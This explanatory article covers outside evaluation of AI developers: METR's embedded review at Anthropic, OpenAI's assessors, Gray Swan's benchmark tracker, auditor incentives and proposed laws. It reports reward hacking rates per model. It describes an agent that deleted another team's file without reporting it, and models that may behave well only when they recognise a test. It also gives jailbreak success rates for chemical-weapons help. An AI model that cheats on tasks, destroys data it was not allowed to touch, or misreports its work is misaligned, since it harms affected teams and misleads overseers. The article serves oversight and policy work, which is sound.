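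In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

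Earlier terms for outside review were weaker. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August report for METR. They worked only from an internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication of their review. Anthropic removed nothing, but a veto makes even a favourable review less convincing, because readers can't know whether the company suppressed others.

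OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their tasks and terms differ. The terms appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
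|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks, unpaid; cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
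| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake, but it also gives the company some control over testimony that might embarrass it.

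Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what it received. It may not publish about internal models, which is a serious limit because the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in were internal. But the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

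Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer. That seems right on the published terms, though OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic had begun before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development. If the speedup is large, a company's models could become dangerous faster than anyone outside can prepare.

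In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the help its researchers got from AI as significant but short of doubling their pace. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version, which METR also saw, was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

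The public statement was therefore literally consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company was well below two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models posed a low catastrophic risk in mid-July, but adds that they may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

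METR also made its own estimate of a slightly different quantity, how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

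Outsiders can't check much of this testing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could publish its overall conclusions and list the kinds of evidence missing, but it acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

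Even so, the arrangement produced a correction that testing through an API could not have. It was not the first correction, as METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

The access also had gaps. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. It relied on records and what staff told it. Staff impressions can be badly misleading. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which was six times METR's estimate of how much faster the models were improving.

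### Testing through an API

Most public information about the safety of AI models comes from their developers, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and has 78 reports on individual models.

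One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, repeating each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

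| Model | Developer | Average share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Chance could explain the difference between 0.8% and 1.1%, but not the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among those that cheated most. Although the tasks were ordinary, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) presents the argument that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. InternetUA cites some support for this from Anthropic research published in August, in which models that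 learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

Gray Swan also measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. The rate is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 51% against Astra and 95% against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse every version of the same trick, and a provider may notice the attempts and close the account.

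The attacker's skill also matters. Gray Swan pays the public to attack models, and in a contest in late November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts worked, but only 1,179 people, roughly a quarter, succeeded at all. They averaged more than 130 successes each, so the average success rate is a poor guide to what a talented attacker could do.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in a model's training data. That avoids one weakness of the published driving pattern in car emissions tests, but readers can't check the questions. Newer models more often recognize a situation as a possible test. This weakens the results of every kind of inspection described here, because a model might behave well only when it recognizes a possible test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

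An outside tester also can't test a model that a company uses only internally, and can't force anyone to fix the problems it finds. Google could retrain or withdraw Gemini 3.8 Flash, but pressure to do so has to come from customers or a regulator. Customers can at least use the tracker to choose a model, and a business that wants an agent to work unsupervised has a strong reason to prefer one that cheats in only 1% of runs.

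Open models are easier to inspect in one respect, because anybody can download their weights and study or retrain them without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models since 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with the developers. METR did the other three without any company's involvement, and all three covered open Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen.

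### Who checks the evaluators?

Investors have long relied on private inspectors. Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) applies research on financial auditors to the new business of checking AI. The usual argument for trusting an auditor is that it has many clients and its reputation is worth more than any one client's fee, so it would be foolish to approve false accounts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient audit would earn an extra $1 million and has a 10% chance of being discovered. An established firm with a reputation worth $50 million would expect to lose $5 million, so it stays honest. A new firm with a reputation worth $2 million would expect to lose only $200,000, so it would profit from leniency. Langenbucher warns that newcomers to AI auditing have this incentive to issue overly positive certificates. Reputation can also fail to keep established firms honest if one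 client brings in most of their income or if the public can't tell a bad audit from a good one. Credit rating agencies, for example, had long-standing reputations before the 2008 financial crisis.

One remedy would be *strict liability*, which makes auditors pay for harm they failed to prevent, even if they were careful. Langenbucher rejects this for AI because accountants have settled rules to apply, while researchers still disagree about what "fair" or "explainable" means for an AI system. The public may also assume that a certificate covers everything when the auditor checked only one narrow question. Auditors facing lawsuits they could not defend against would protect themselves by checking excessively, and their clients would pay for it.

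Langenbucher instead wants auditors to publish their methods and standards in aggregate and give each client's system a short certificate or score. Public authorities would accredit auditors and check their independence, as the EU does with *notified bodies*, the organisations that certify certain products. Each client would also need something like an audit committee, a board group that deals with the auditor. OpenAI already has a version of this, since its foundation's safety committee receives Transluce's unredacted report. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make assessments easier to compare.

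METR takes no payment for these assessments, so the usual worry about fees doesn't apply. But it can't do them without the free access and computing that the companies provide. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw.

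In its November findings, METR publicly criticised how Anthropic had described its own progress, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. The objection about authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, can't ask its supervisor to leave. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the approach "may not amount to much" if companies withhold access or ignore the findings.

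Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Goodfire's financial independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz describes its role at OpenAI as close to contract work and notes a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Gray Swan sells security products to the same industry that it ranks. These ties don't show that either company's results are wrong, but accreditation of the kind Langenbucher proposes would force somebody to examine such conflicts.

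### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law on inspections has to define what inspectors may inspect. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law cover large AI developers, whatever models they make. A company would be covered if, for example, it spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They expect this to cover about five to ten American companies.

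The main argument against a threshold based on one model's training is that it misses too much. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By then OpenAI had developed o1, which improved mainly by learning to reason at length before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming and almost certainly took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Such models also do better with more time to think, so their ability isn't fixed when training ends.

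Counting the operations used in training is difficult because it is unclear what to include. Examples are work lost when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and the computing that another model used to write the training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could decide what counts, but that different states would decide differently and companies would design their training to stay just under the limit.

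Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fell below 10²⁶ operations strengthens the case for regulating companies based on their spending, because almost any sensible spending threshold would cover Anthropic. Rules for companies can also cover conduct that doesn't involve a finished model, such as how a developer guards its research secrets or prevents an insider from sabotaging its safety systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* already takes partly this approach. It assesses companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for a release, and considers whether their internal agents have the means, motive and opportunity to operate without permission.

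A spending threshold also has problems. It would miss a small group that strips the safeguards from an open model, and it might miss a developer that saves money through distillation. It would do little about a foreign company such as Moonshot, which can publish weights without selling anything in the United States. Companies could try to stay below the threshold by moving spending to partners or subsidiaries, just as they could manipulate a count of operations. The threshold could also cover a large firm that spends heavily on AI that poses no unusual danger.

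Gray Swan's results also suggest that a favourable judgement of a company would be a poor guide to each of its products, since Google's models cheated in anywhere from 8.0% to 62.8% of runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep rules for models as part of a broader system. That seems right, with a company's size determining whether it must admit inspectors, who then test its models one by one. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which any such law would cover, but self-interest is not an obvious explanation for the proposal because it would add to OpenAI's duties.

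### A lawsuit and three bills

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, the day the company announced its four assessors. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegation.

The suit relies on liability and meets Shavell's conditions fairly well, because everybody knows who ran the agents and OpenAI has the money to pay for the damage from a break-in. But such suits might give companies a reason to keep embedded assessors' access narrow unless the law requires more, because an assessor's candid report could become evidence against the company.

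Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on the most advanced models, none of which was law by December 4. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies most on inspection. It would set no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have to decide what counts as dangerous largely case by case. That would let them respond to unforeseen risks. But the judges in Bernstein's encryption case were troubled by officials' broad discretion over what people may publish, and a developer of open weights could make a similar challenge.

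Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It is the closest of the three to the "FDA for AI" that the White House dropped in June, and would make the voluntary review compulsory. Companies would then have the same reason to cooperate with testers that drug makers have before approval.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, combines inspection with liability. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and, unlike METR, could not be dismissed by them. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties, which seems to describe the Hugging Face attack. The government could also require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start. AI models often last only 10–15 months, so many of those on sale when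 the bill passed would no longer be on sale when inspections began.
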